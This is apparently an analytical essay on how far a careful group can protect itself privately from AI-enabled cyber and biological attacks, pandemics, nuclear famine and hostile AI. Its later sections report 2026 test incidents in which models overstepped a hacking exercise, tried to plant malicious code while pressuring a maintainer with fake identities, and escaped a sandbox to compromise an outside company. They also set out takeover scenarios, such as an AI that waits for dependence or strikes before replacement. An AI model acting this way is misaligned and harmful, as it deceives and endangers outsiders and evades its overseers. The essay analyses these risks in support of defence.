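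Slow patching can have a large effect. Suppose defenders and attackers each find 90% of a program's 100 flaws. A customer who installs every fix faces 9 usable flaws on average. One who installs only a third of the fixes is protected against 30 flaws instead of 90, and faces 63 usable ones on average.

Murphy and Stone think such firms have escaped so far mainly because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. If an attack takes $5,000 worth of expert labour and brings in $2,000 on average, nobody motivated by money will attempt it. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same firm becomes worth attacking, even though its defences are no worse. Murphy and Stone expect many firms to invest more in defence only after attacks substantially damage them.

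At the start of December, the best AI models became more capable again. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, even though its designers had not planted a flaw in it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to patch within hours. A rich and careful group could probably follow that advice, but only for the systems it controls.

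None of this evidence concerns the kind of catastrophe that matters most to such a group. The NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Criminals who want ransoms need victims who can pay. The rise in attacks shows that attacking has become easier, which would also help the few people who want to do as much damage as possible, but it is weak evidence of how many such people there are.

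### AI and biological weapons

The evidence on biology is thinner because nobody can lawfully test whether AI helps people make a real weapon, so researchers use harmless tasks that resemble parts of the process. Bengio and colleagues report that one recent model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In one study, AI systems without safeguards helped people substantially more than internet access alone did with tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they were small and used weaker models.

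Researchers have also used an AI model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria rather than people. Would-be attackers still need equipment, controlled materials and the skill to carry out difficult procedures, and some experts think these obstacles remain serious for novices. Several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. But these safeguards do not cover most specialised AI tools for biology, which are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them.

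AI could make biological attacks easier without making defence more expensive. If an attack that once required $10 million worth of expertise now requires $1 million, R has risen tenfold, even if the defender needs the same filters and vaccines as before. A group whose filters already stop every airborne pathogen would be no worse off in any single attack, but it would face more attacks, because many more people can raise $1 million than $10 million. In the earlier model of a hundred holders, AI would increase the number of holders rather than the harm each could do.

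AI also helps with drug discovery and diagnosis, so defenders gain too. They probably gain more slowly, because a drug, unlike a weapon, has to pass safety trials and be produced on a large scale.

### Doubts about the balance

One sceptical view is that new technology has rarely shifted the balance between attack and defence for long, because both sides usually get the same tools and people take more precautions when attacks become easier. This is a fair warning against assuming that defences will stay the same when a new weapon appears. But even if the number of victims stays level, protection can become more expensive, and a poor group might be unable to afford it.

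The balance has also shifted a great deal in at least one major case. As Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) note in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, machine guns and barbed wire had tilted it far towards defence before the First World War. Most analysts failed to notice, and years of trench warfare took the states involved by surprise. The example supports the claim that people forecast the balance badly more than the claim that it seldom moves. It should make us equally cautious about forecasts that AI will favour attackers and about reassuring ones.

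A more fundamental objection is that no single balance exists. The Course Correct, a blog about catastrophic risks, illustrates this with imaginary countries. Seizing half of a mountainous neighbour's territory might cost an attacker three times as much as the defence, while seizing all of it might cost only as much as the defence, because the neighbour has too few people to guard the whole country. The ratio depends on who is fighting, where and for what, so a technology that favours defence in one conflict may make no difference in another.

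Strategy matters as well as technology. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, argued that the best predictor of who wins a war between a strong and a weak side is how their strategies interact, and that the weak side's strategy can make the strong side's power irrelevant. If this is right, a large advantage in spending may not protect a group that prepares for the wrong kind of attack.

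The Course Correct also describes how a defence could backfire. One country has contagious biological weapons but doesn't use them for fear that the disease would spread back to its people. Its neighbour then builds an impenetrable border wall against invasion. The wall would also keep the disease inside the neighbour's borders, so the first country can now attack more safely. The same could happen to a careful group that sealed itself off. While its members mix with everyone else, an attacker has a reason not to release a pathogen among them, unless the attacker is willing to die. That reason disappears if the group's barriers would contain the outbreak.

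These objections count against using one number for every kind of conflict, but they are less reassuring to the group, because an attacker can choose the method. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, note that the same AI system can favour offence in one field and defence in another. If R were 0.1 for computer attacks and 10 for pathogens, an attacker with the skills for both would use a pathogen, and the group's excellent computer security would not help.

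### Time to adapt

Defenders may get powerful AI before most attackers do. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, observes that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls quickly after somebody first achieves it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Trying to keep a dangerous capability from everyone permanently would therefore require increasingly intrusive controls that worked less and less well.

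Toner, who writes about AI policy, proposes using the delay as an "adaptation buffer". Once the leading developers have a capability, everyone else has some warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments and companies can use that time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the new capability into defensive software, monitor diseases and stockpile protective equipment. They can also lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

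Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems people build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They call for more effort to reduce the harm from capabilities that have already spread.

Some evidence suggests that early access helps. Google used an AI system to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the flaw was fixed before the affected version reached the public. The large numbers of patches in 2026 are further evidence. But the NCSC's findings show that a head start does little for organisations that do not use it. If attackers get a capability a year after defenders do, a company that needs two years to adapt will be exposed for a year.

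Toner accepts that adaptation may not be enough. She would be pessimistic if several new dangers arrived within a few years, perhaps along with economic and political turmoil. A new technique could also make models that are already widely available much better at hacking, leaving no buffer in which to adapt. Her argument is about people who misuse AI, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escaped human control.

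A careful group could use a buffer to protect its own members, for example by buying masks before other people saw the need. Other measures on Toner's list depend on outsiders. Even if the group's DNA suppliers screen every order for dangerous sequences, an attacker can still buy from a supplier elsewhere that does not.

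## What isolation, shelters and stockpiles have protected

No group has yet had to shelter from a pathogen designed to kill everyone. The nearest evidence comes from natural pandemics, in which some places kept a disease out and their neighbours did not, and from models of the famine that might follow a nuclear war. The pandemics were much milder than the catastrophes in question, and the famines, which would be severe enough, have only been modelled.

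### The two Samoas in 1918

American Samoa and Western Samoa (now Samoa) belong to the same chain of islands in the South Pacific. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 19% and 22% of the people in Western Samoa, the highest recorded death rate of any country or territory in that pandemic. On 23 November 1918, American Samoa began holding everyone who arrived by ship in quarantine for five days. Influenza did not reach American Samoa until 1920, and officials then recorded no deaths from it in a population of about 8,000.

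In *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (2008), McLeod, Baker and colleagues looked for records of border control in 25 South Pacific jurisdictions and found them for 11. Four places met their standard for strict quarantine, which required officials to monitor all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting anyone ashore.

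| Place | Border control | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict, 5 days | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict, 7 days | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict, 7 days | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict, 7 days | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | None that was systematic | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Partial | 52 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | About 220 |

The contrast between American and Western Samoa probably exaggerates the effect of quarantine. Western Samoa also suffered from food shortages and a lack of medical help, and New Zealand had a fairly low death rate without any systematic quarantine. Australia and New Zealand are a better comparison, and their death rates differed about threefold.

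All four strict quarantines eventually ended or failed, yet death rates stayed low when influenza arrived. McLeod and colleagues do not know why. The virus may have become milder by then, though they found little good evidence for this. A group that delays some other pathogen therefore cannot assume that its death rate will also stay low once the pathogen arrives.

According to *Back to the Future*, a review of lessons from 1918, most countries that tried maritime quarantine failed, either because the virus had already arrived or because infected people had no symptoms yet. Fiji and Tahiti let passengers without symptoms go ashore, and those passengers brought the disease with them. Australia protected New Caledonia by quarantining ships leaving Australian ports. Influenza finally reached New Caledonia in July 1921 on ships from Sydney and Wallis Island.

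Still, 8,000 people who were not wealthy kept out a disease that killed a fifth of their neighbours. In the earlier shielding formula, d was close to 100%. This clearly contradicts the claim that private shielding is always weak or costly, although a tiny population with few visiting ships was about the easiest to shield.

### Closed borders in COVID-19

By 2009 commercial flights reached every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and Pitcairn. *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*, a study of that year's influenza pandemic, judged that air travel had made timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them. But in 2020 most of them closed their borders quickly and kept them closed for a long time.

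New Zealand banned most arrivals from 20 March 2020 to 26 February 2022, a total of 709 days. Returning citizens spent 14 days in quarantine facilities, which leaked several times. Leaks were likely even if quarantine rarely failed. Suppose that 20 infected travellers arrive each month and one in a hundred causes a leak. That is 2.4 leaks a year on average, and the chance of a year without any is about 9%. Cutting arrivals to a tenth raises that chance to 79%. Because some infections got past quarantine, New Zealand also used lockdowns, testing and contact tracing to stamp out outbreaks.

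*Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Senanayake and Lyon, 2025) compared deaths from 2020 to 2023 with the number expected from earlier trends. It found 2,849 extra deaths, an excess of 2.0%, while many similar countries had an excess close to 10%. At 10%, New Zealand would have had about 14,000 extra deaths, so it avoided roughly 11,000.

That figure is uncertain. Plank and colleagues previously estimated 1,040 extra deaths, but raised the estimate after a new census showed that the country had fewer old people than statisticians had thought. The estimate also depends on which earlier years set the trend. Using 2016–2019 gives a figure slightly below zero, while using 2011–2019 gives about 4,100. Even the highest of these estimates is far below 14,000.

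The cost is harder to estimate. Newstalk ZB reported that the New Zealand Treasury put the total cost of the pandemic at NZ$66 billion, or about NZ$13,000 per person. Dividing this by 11,000 deaths gives NZ$6 million for each death avoided, but this overstates the cost of isolation because the total covers more than closing the border, and countries that let the virus spread also spent heavily on their economies.

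### Why the closures ended

New Zealand gave up elimination in late 2021, during a wave of the more contagious Delta variant. The NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, in *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), attributed the change to much more transmissible variants and a population increasingly tired of restrictions. Suppose a lockdown prevents 70% of infections. If each case would otherwise infect three people, it now infects 0.9 on average and the outbreak shrinks. With a more transmissible variant, where each case would otherwise infect six, the same lockdown leaves the average at 1.8 and the outbreak grows.

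The commission judged the initial response a success and the overall response good, but found that the government had adapted too slowly to the later variants. *Covid-19 Inquiry*, by Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues, quotes the commission's warning that elimination strategies are "difficult to exit" and its advice that governments present them as temporary from the start.

New Zealand's exit went well largely because of vaccines. The Public Health Communication Centre, a New Zealand research group, cites an estimate that vaccination saved 6,650 lives there between January 2022 and June 2023. But the time gained from a closure does not guarantee a safe exit. In Hong Kong, elimination kept deaths very low in 2020 and 2021, but the Omicron variant caused a large epidemic in 2022 (Xin, Law and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths*).

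New Zealand did not make those vaccines. Baker and colleagues note that it depends almost entirely on other countries for pandemic vaccines and protective equipment. Its isolation protected it until laboratories and factories elsewhere, which were still running, produced a vaccine. If a pandemic destroyed those laboratories and factories, an island might keep the disease out just as well but never receive a vaccine.

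### Wealth, geography and early action

New Zealand is rich, remote and well governed, and it acted early, so its success alone cannot show which of these mattered. Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, compared 193 countries in 2020 and 2021. Islands had 65 age-adjusted excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 in other countries. Five countries with explicit policies to keep out or eliminate the virus (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan) had slightly fewer deaths than expected.

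The next table divides the richest and poorest thirds of countries by how long they closed their borders completely. "Short" and "long" mean below and above the median for the row.

| Excess deaths per 100,000, 2020–21 | Never closed completely | Short closure | Long closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor islands | No cases | 152.6 | 12.2 |
| Rich islands | 45.4 | 29.3 | 28.9 |
| Poor countries elsewhere | 228.0 | 320.6 | 279.8 |
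| Rich countries elsewhere | 39.4 | 87.4 | 93.7 |

On the mainland, poor countries had several times as many excess deaths as rich ones. Long border closures made little difference there, perhaps because people and goods keep crossing land borders, or because governments closed for longer when they were already in trouble. Poor islands with long closures apparently did better than rich mainland countries. If that is right, being an island and closing the border for a long time can make up for a lack of wealth.

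However, the average of 12.2 rests on only seven islands, with a standard deviation of 32.4. Six values of zero and one of about 86 would produce both figures. The six Oceanian countries with the longest closures average 0.0 with no variation. Six places are very unlikely to have had exactly the number of deaths that demographers expected, so these zeros may be assumptions in the underlying estimates rather than counts. The finding for poor islands is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears in the table.

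Good government could also explain the link between longer border closures and fewer deaths. Boyd and colleagues found this link across 36 islands, even after adjusting for national income. When they also adjusted for corruption, which they could do for only 19 islands, the link was no longer statistically significant. Honest and competent governments may have closed their borders for longer and also protected their people better in other ways.

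Being an island was not enough to prevent excess deaths. *Lessons learned and lessons missed*, a study of 40 industrialised countries and US states before mass vaccination, found that deaths over 52 weeks were 15–20% above the expected level in England and Wales, and 3–6% below it in Iceland, Australia and New Zealand. Norway, which has long land borders, saw no detectable change in deaths. Iceland never fully closed to European tourists and relied on testing and quarantine instead.

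Geography also affects which policies governments choose. *The impact of government responses to the COVID-19 pandemic on GDP growth* found that island countries were between 12 and 18 percentage points more likely than others to try to eliminate the virus, with weaker evidence that dependence on trade discouraged elimination. Trade was about 56% of GDP in New Zealand and 120% in Switzerland. The study suggests that New Zealand might have rejected elimination if it had been in central Europe and depended heavily on trade. A careful group scattered across several continents is more like Switzerland, or worse off, because it has no border to close.

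Boyd and colleagues found no consistent link between closure and economic growth. But they measured growth as the change in a five-year average, which would smooth out a sharp one-year slump. In the richest third of countries, those with long closures had lower growth than those with short ones.

### What vaccinated countries could still lose

A rich country can buy vaccines for its own people and still depend on customers and suppliers who have none. Çakmaklı, Demiralp and colleagues (2021), in *The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations*, estimated the cost of this dependence by combining an epidemic model with data on trade among 65 countries and 35 industries. They concluded that rich countries would bear up to 49% of the global economic cost of the pandemic in 2021 even if they vaccinated everyone at home.

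In the scenario researchers considered more realistic, rich countries finished vaccinating within four months, while developing countries vaccinated half their people by the end of the year. An article for Gavi, *The $4 trillion economic cost of not vaccinating the entire world*, put the global loss in a similar scenario at about $4 trillion, rising to $9 trillion if developing countries vaccinated nobody. Rich countries lose through missing parts and materials, more expensive imports, and weaker demand for their exports. The weaker demand alone would cost them nearly $400 billion, according to a column in YetkinReport.

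Rich countries produce more than half of the world's output, so an upper limit of 49% does not mean that private protection failed. The researchers acknowledged in VoxEU that rich countries would lose a smaller percentage of GDP than developing ones. Vaccination at home therefore gave some economic protection in the model, as well as protecting lives.

The pandemic was an imperfect test of the estimate. Rich countries took longer than four months to vaccinate their people, and many of the poorest countries had vaccinated far less than half of theirs by the end of 2021. Parts shortages and higher import prices followed, much as the model implies, but they also had other causes, including a surge in demand for goods. Delta and Omicron infected many vaccinated people, so rich countries had large outbreaks that the scenario left out.

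Boyd and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund projection that the pandemic would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion through 2024. That total covers every cause and several years, so it neither confirms nor refutes an estimate that incomplete vaccination cost $4 trillion in 2021. It is believable that incomplete vaccination caused losses, but their size remains uncertain. The estimate supports a limited version of the non-excludability claim, that a careful group could protect most of its members' lives but not all of their income.

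### Respirators, clean air and sealed refuges

The pandemic record is good evidence about accidents and natural outbreaks, but much weaker evidence about attacks. Neither influenza nor COVID-19 was tailored to defeat a particular refuge. COVID-19 variants did come to spread too fast for New Zealand's lockdowns, but natural selection favoured them because they spread well everywhere. Someone engineering a pathogen could study a group's defences first. American Samoa's five-day quarantine, for example, would not have stopped a disease that took two weeks to cause symptoms. AI may make such attacks easier.

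Proposals for protection against an unknown pathogen usually include respirators, cleaner indoor air and sealed refuges. Respirators and air filters both work before anyone has identified the pathogen, but respirators work only while people wear them. Someone who wears a perfect respirator for 90% of the time they are exposed still breathes in 10% of what they would have without it. If the respirator blocks only 95% of particles, that rises to 14.5%. Making this respirator comfortable enough to keep on would help more than perfecting its filter.

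Costs vary enormously between measures. The prices in this table are round numbers chosen to show how the totals grow. 800 million people is about a tenth of the world's population.

| Measure | Assumed cost per person | 5 million people | 800 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirator | $30 | $150 million | $24 billion |
| Air filters for homes and workplaces | $200 | $1 billion | $160 billion |
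| Place in a sealed refuge | $200,000 | $1 trillion | $160 trillion |

At these prices, even a large group could afford respirators and filters for all its members. Refuges for 800 million people would cost more than the whole world produces in a year, so a large group could shelter only a few of its members in them. A refuge for a thousand people would cost $200 million and might preserve the group's culture and values, but nearly everyone who paid for it would be outside it.

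The members of a group can stay at home only while others supply water, electricity and food, so those workers need the best respirators, even if they don't belong to the group. If they fall ill or refuse to come in, a household with excellent filters may lose the power to run them. Even a selfish group therefore has a reason to protect some outsiders.

Baker and colleagues recommend practising with ordinary winter infections, which call for many of the same measures as a pandemic, including ventilation, filtration and respirators in crowded indoor places. They say New Zealand currently does badly on these. They also want a process for closing the border rapidly when a disease passes a set threshold of infectiousness and severity. They cite modelling that puts the chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at about 20% per decade. At that rate, the chance of at least one within fifty years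 is 67%, so equipment and skills would have to be maintained for a long time between uses.

Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, would be harder to protect against. Biologists who warn against creating them fear that immune systems, which recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, might fail to detect them. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack them. Mirror bacteria could then persist in soil and water and infect people, animals and plants.

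A respirator would still trap mirror bacteria, because filtration does not depend on the handedness of their molecules. People sheltering from a pandemic can leave when it ends, perhaps after two years, but they would need protection from mirror bacteria indefinitely if the bacteria settled permanently in the soil. If 2% of a sheltered population died each year from lapses in protection, and no births replaced them, about half would be dead after 34 years. The group would also need protected farmland or a way to grow food indoors.

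Nobody has made mirror bacteria, so it is uncertain whether they would spread like this. But if the fears are right, mirror bacteria are the clearest biological example of why a minority cannot secure its own survival. A group might hold out for a while, at great expense and in conditions few people would choose, but preventing anyone from making the bacteria would be far cheaper.

### Famine after a nuclear war

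A nuclear war could cause hunger even in countries that aren't targeted, because soot from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere, spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Researchers have combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food would be left after wars of different sizes.

| Soot | Weapons exploded | People killed directly | People without food after two years |
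|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The two smaller wars are between India and Pakistan, and the largest is mainly between the United States, its allies and Russia. In the model, famine threatens between nine and fifteen times as many people as the explosions kill, and most of those at risk of famine live in countries that took no part in the war. The figures are based on the 2010 population of the countries covered, which was 6.7 billion, and on the assumptions that international food trade stops completely, that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country gives a survival ration to as many people as it can.

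How well wealth protects a country depends heavily on whether trade continues. If exporters keep their food, a rich country that normally imports most of its grain cannot buy what it needs. Yet in the same models' 47 Tg case, there is enough food to keep everyone on Earth alive if people eat all the livestock feed, waste nothing and share equally across borders. Much of the predicted famine therefore results from poor distribution, and a group that can still trade has much better prospects than one that cannot.

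A group could also store food in advance. A person can survive on roughly 1,900 kilocalories a day, or about 200 kg of wheat a year, so five years' supply is about a tonne. At $300 per tonne, excluding storage, supplying five million people would cost $1.5 billion, which a rich small country could easily afford. Supplying 800 million people would cost $240 billion, which a large rich group could also afford, but it would take 800 million tonnes, roughly the world's annual wheat harvest. The group would have to build up the stock over many years so that its purchases didn't cause hunger.

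Australia does unusually well in these models. Without trade, wheat would supply almost half of its calories, and the model shows Australian wheat yields rising or falling only slightly. That result is reassuring but rather fragile, because it depends on how a single crop responds. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Both might have to cope with large numbers of refugees.

### The dispute over soot

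All these numbers depend on how much soot would reach the stratosphere, where it can stay for years. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere fairly quickly. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, found major uncertainties at every step. Modern cities may burn differently from those that burned in the Second World War, and nobody knows how well rubble burns or how high the smoke would rise.

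The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say which estimates were right, but it criticised some earlier work for assuming that countries would use their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. The largest war it proposed for future studies involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in the 150 Tg case. This makes the most extreme famine seem less likely, but the reduction in soot can't be calculated from the number of warheads alone, because it also depends on the targets.

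According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), scientists at universities and civilian laboratories mostly expect nuclear war to cause severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. Both sides largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether it would get there. Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories' interests have influenced their judgement, though he accepts that many of the uncertainties are real. His suspicion is reasonable, but it is not evidence about how cities would burn. A United Nations panel is due to report on the subject in 2027.

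The dispute over how much soot would rise should matter much more to a careful group in Europe than to one in Tasmania. If little soot rises, a neutral country far from the fighting would probably escape the worst, so staying out of the war would be a good private defence. If a great deal rises, people in most northern countries could starve whether or not their countries fought, while Australia and New Zealand might still feed themselves.

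### Islands as refuges

In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, Boyd and Wilson (2022) looked for island nations that could feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter, then compared them on other sources of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu scored best. Some of these countries are poor, which again suggests that wealth is not the main requirement.

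Their case study of New Zealand was less encouraging. The country might have enough food, but the food would be of little use to cities without fuel for harvesters and lorries. New Zealand's energy supply has weak points, and the country cannot manufacture many essential parts. They warned that without better preparation, failures in these systems could cause society to break down rapidly.

The earlier paper *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2019) proposed ranking islands as places where humanity could survive a pandemic. It left open whether a chosen island could close its borders fast enough, and how its residents would feel about the choice. Experience with COVID-19 suggests that an island probably could close in time, at least for a disease that took weeks to spread around the world. Boyd and Wilson's aim, however, was to save the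 species rather than any particular group.

*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on resilience to nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, pandemics and the large-scale loss of electricity and other infrastructure. It concluded that no place is resilient to all of these. Australia did well against the widest range, but even Australia would need continued trade and international cooperation. Isolation, self-sufficiency, good government and decentralisation all tended to help, though they often conflict. For example, an island that gives up trade to become self-sufficient may lose the industry it would need to repair its power grid.

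The ranking of countries is only a rough guide. Jehn and colleagues counted how often each country appeared in the literature or seemed to fit the factors described there, and they accepted a factor even if only one document mentioned it. Well-studied countries such as Australia and New Zealand therefore had an advantage. But the conclusion that no refuge protects against every danger does not depend much on the ranking. The lack of such a refuge is a serious problem for a group that must choose where to live before it knows what will happen.

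Wealthy people may also be unable to get into a refuge once they need one. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners within three weeks of its first reported case of COVID-19 and kept it closed for nearly two years. A California resident with a well-stocked bunker there would have had to arrive before the closure or persuade the government to make an exception.

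## Protection from an AI system released by someone else

An island can keep out a virus by closing its border, but a capable AI system, unlike a virus, could notice the closure and look for another way in. It might find the one port still open to supply ships, or wait until the border reopened. It could also copy itself onto other computers, earn or steal money, and hire people to do what it could not do itself.

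Uneven defences are much less useful against an attacker that can choose its method. Suppose a group would survive 95% of attacks on its computers, 90% of attacks with drones and 40% of attacks with pathogens. If the three kinds were equally common, the group would survive 75% of attacks. If the attacker always chose pathogens, the group would survive only 40%. Human attackers choose their methods too, but few people are skilled in all three. A single AI system might be skilled in all of them, and thousands of copies could probe the group's defences at once and learn from each failure.

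An AI system could do useful work for years, spread through companies and governments, and attack only when too many of them depended on it. A careful group that never bought the system could still rely on a bank or power company that had bought it. A less capable system might attack early, using whatever weaknesses it could find. This could make sense even with poor odds of success if its developers were about to replace it.

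Unlike a pathogen, a hostile AI also needs chips and electricity, which belong to somebody. If the AI isn't doing what the owner wants, the owner will usually help to shut it down, whereas nobody can switch off an epidemic.

### Incidents in 2026

So far, the clearest evidence that one organisation's AI can act against outsiders comes from tests that went wrong. The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, models went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a real software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

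The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the model to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means. AISI was unsure to what extent the model thought it was in a fictional exercise.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said in July that its models had escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's response in August included the pause and new monitoring. Automated tools are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

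AISI's test does not show that an AI system was trying to take power, could keep itself running without its developer's computers, or could defeat a well-prepared defender. The figure of 10 runs in 122 is also not an estimate of how often models misbehave in ordinary use. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

The incidents support the premise that a system can endanger outsiders who had no part in running it. They give less support to the premise that private shielding is weak, because the software maintainer's ordinary caution stopped the malicious code. AISI warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The outsiders also had no control over the settings that exposed them. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models were supposed to be in a simulation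 without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

### What a group's own AI can do for it

If the careful group had AI systems that reliably did what it asked, they could find flaws in its software before attackers did, speed up vaccine design, and warn members when somebody was trying to manipulate them. They could also invest its money as well as anyone else's AI could, which the strategy-stealing assumption requires. The group's own systems would no longer endanger anyone, but in the model of a hundred holders, that alone barely improves the chance of survival.

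Reliable AI gives the group no control over other people's systems. If its AI found a dangerous system running abroad, the group might have no lawful way to stop it. A private security company may protect its customers' computers but has few rights over anyone else's. Police normally have to wait for a crime, and their powers end at the border. An army or intelligence service can operate abroad, but the government there might treat that as an act of war.

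This matters mainly when the dangerous system's owner doesn't want it stopped, either because the owner ordered the attack or because the owner doesn't believe there is any danger. The group then has to persuade the owner or the owner's government, and having better AI of its own helps only by making its warning more convincing.

### Lawful defenders and lawless attackers

One reason for pessimism is that a hostile AI could rob banks, break into data centres and blackmail officials, while an AI working for a law-abiding owner could not. A hostile AI might even gain control through persuasion and ordinary business, without committing a crime that would allow the police to act.

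This is a real handicap, but law-abiding owners would probably start far ahead. Suppose they have 99% of the world's computing power and can lawfully use only a tenth of it for defence. They would still have almost ten times as much as an outlaw with 1%. The outlaw would win only if R, the amount of defence spending that a dollar of attack can overcome, were about 10 or more. Banks, telephone companies and chip makers would also cooperate with the lawful side, and governments can change the law in an emergency. The outlaw would have to hide, and every theft would risk exposure.

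But that calculation pools all the lawful owners. A group with a tenth of the world's computing power, under the same legal limits, could use only 1% of the world's total for defence, no more than the outlaw has. It would lose if R were even slightly above 1. The lawful side's advantage therefore depends on other owners cooperating, which the group cannot bring about alone.

### Whether one way in is enough

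Several imperfect layers can make a good defence. If an attack must get past three independent layers, and each fails one time in five, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. But each layer protects only the route it is on. Suppose there are five routes to catastrophe, four with three such layers and one with a single layer. The chance that at least one route is open is about 22.5%, and nearly all of that comes from the route with a single layer.

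Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and writes about defensive technology, thinks we can survive attackers having the advantage in one area. Cannons made castles useless, for example, but it is not clear that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. A sceptic might doubt that excellent computer security can make up for a poor defence against disease.

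An AI released by someone else is easier to stop if it needs several successes than if it needs only one. If an attack has three parts, each with an independent even chance of success, it works one time in eight when all three must succeed and seven times in eight when any one is enough. An AI trying to run the world would probably need several successes, because killing people would not keep power stations and chip factories running. Killing most people might take only one. The careful group wants above all to survive, so the pessimists' premise that one success is enough is fairly strong for its purposes.

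### Obedient AI in many hands

Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argued that disaster could still happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

1. Developers learn to build AI that is about as capable as people and follows orders.
2. Nobody uses the first such AI to stop others from building more, because trying would be risky or bloody.
3. More and more people get AI that can improve itself.
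4. Whoever attacks first probably wins, by hiding while their AI becomes more intelligent and develops new weapons.
5. Somebody ruthless does this while better people are still hoping for peace. The result may be extinction or a permanent dystopia.

Herd assumes that AI will follow orders, which favors the optimistic view. AISI's test gives some reason to doubt this assumption, because the model deceived people without being told to.

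Two days after publishing, Herd added that he was less sure nobody would intervene. The danger seemed so obvious that the first groups with such AI would probably try to stop it from spreading, even at some risk. Such intervention would make the disaster less likely, but a small group would then depend on the goodwill of whoever had taken control. He hopes that those in charge will declare a global moratorium and share the benefits of their AI widely enough for other governments to accept it.

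The advantage of attacking first depends on growing faster than everyone else. Suppose a secret project starts with 0.1% of the world's resources and doubles them every month, while everyone else doubles theirs once a year. The project overtakes the rest of the world in about eleven months. If the others double theirs every two months, overtaking them takes about twenty months. If both sides grow equally fast, the project never catches up. Critics of Herd's argument point out that AI should help defenders grow too. His best reply is that decent people will be slower to turn everything they own into factories and weapons.

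Secrecy is a harder problem for the attacker. After ten doublings the project would be about a thousand times its original size, and somebody would probably notice the energy and materials it was using. Herd suggests that the project could build underground or far from Earth. That might work for an extremely capable AI, but it would also slow the early growth that the plan depends on.

Herd cites Eli Tyre, who reached a similar conclusion by asking what kind of technology would decide a war between powerful AI systems. Tyre expects it to favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and to be cheap or easy to conceal, mainly because attackers will look for methods with these features. That is a good reason to expect attackers to use the most dangerous method available, but it does not show that a method with all these features exists.

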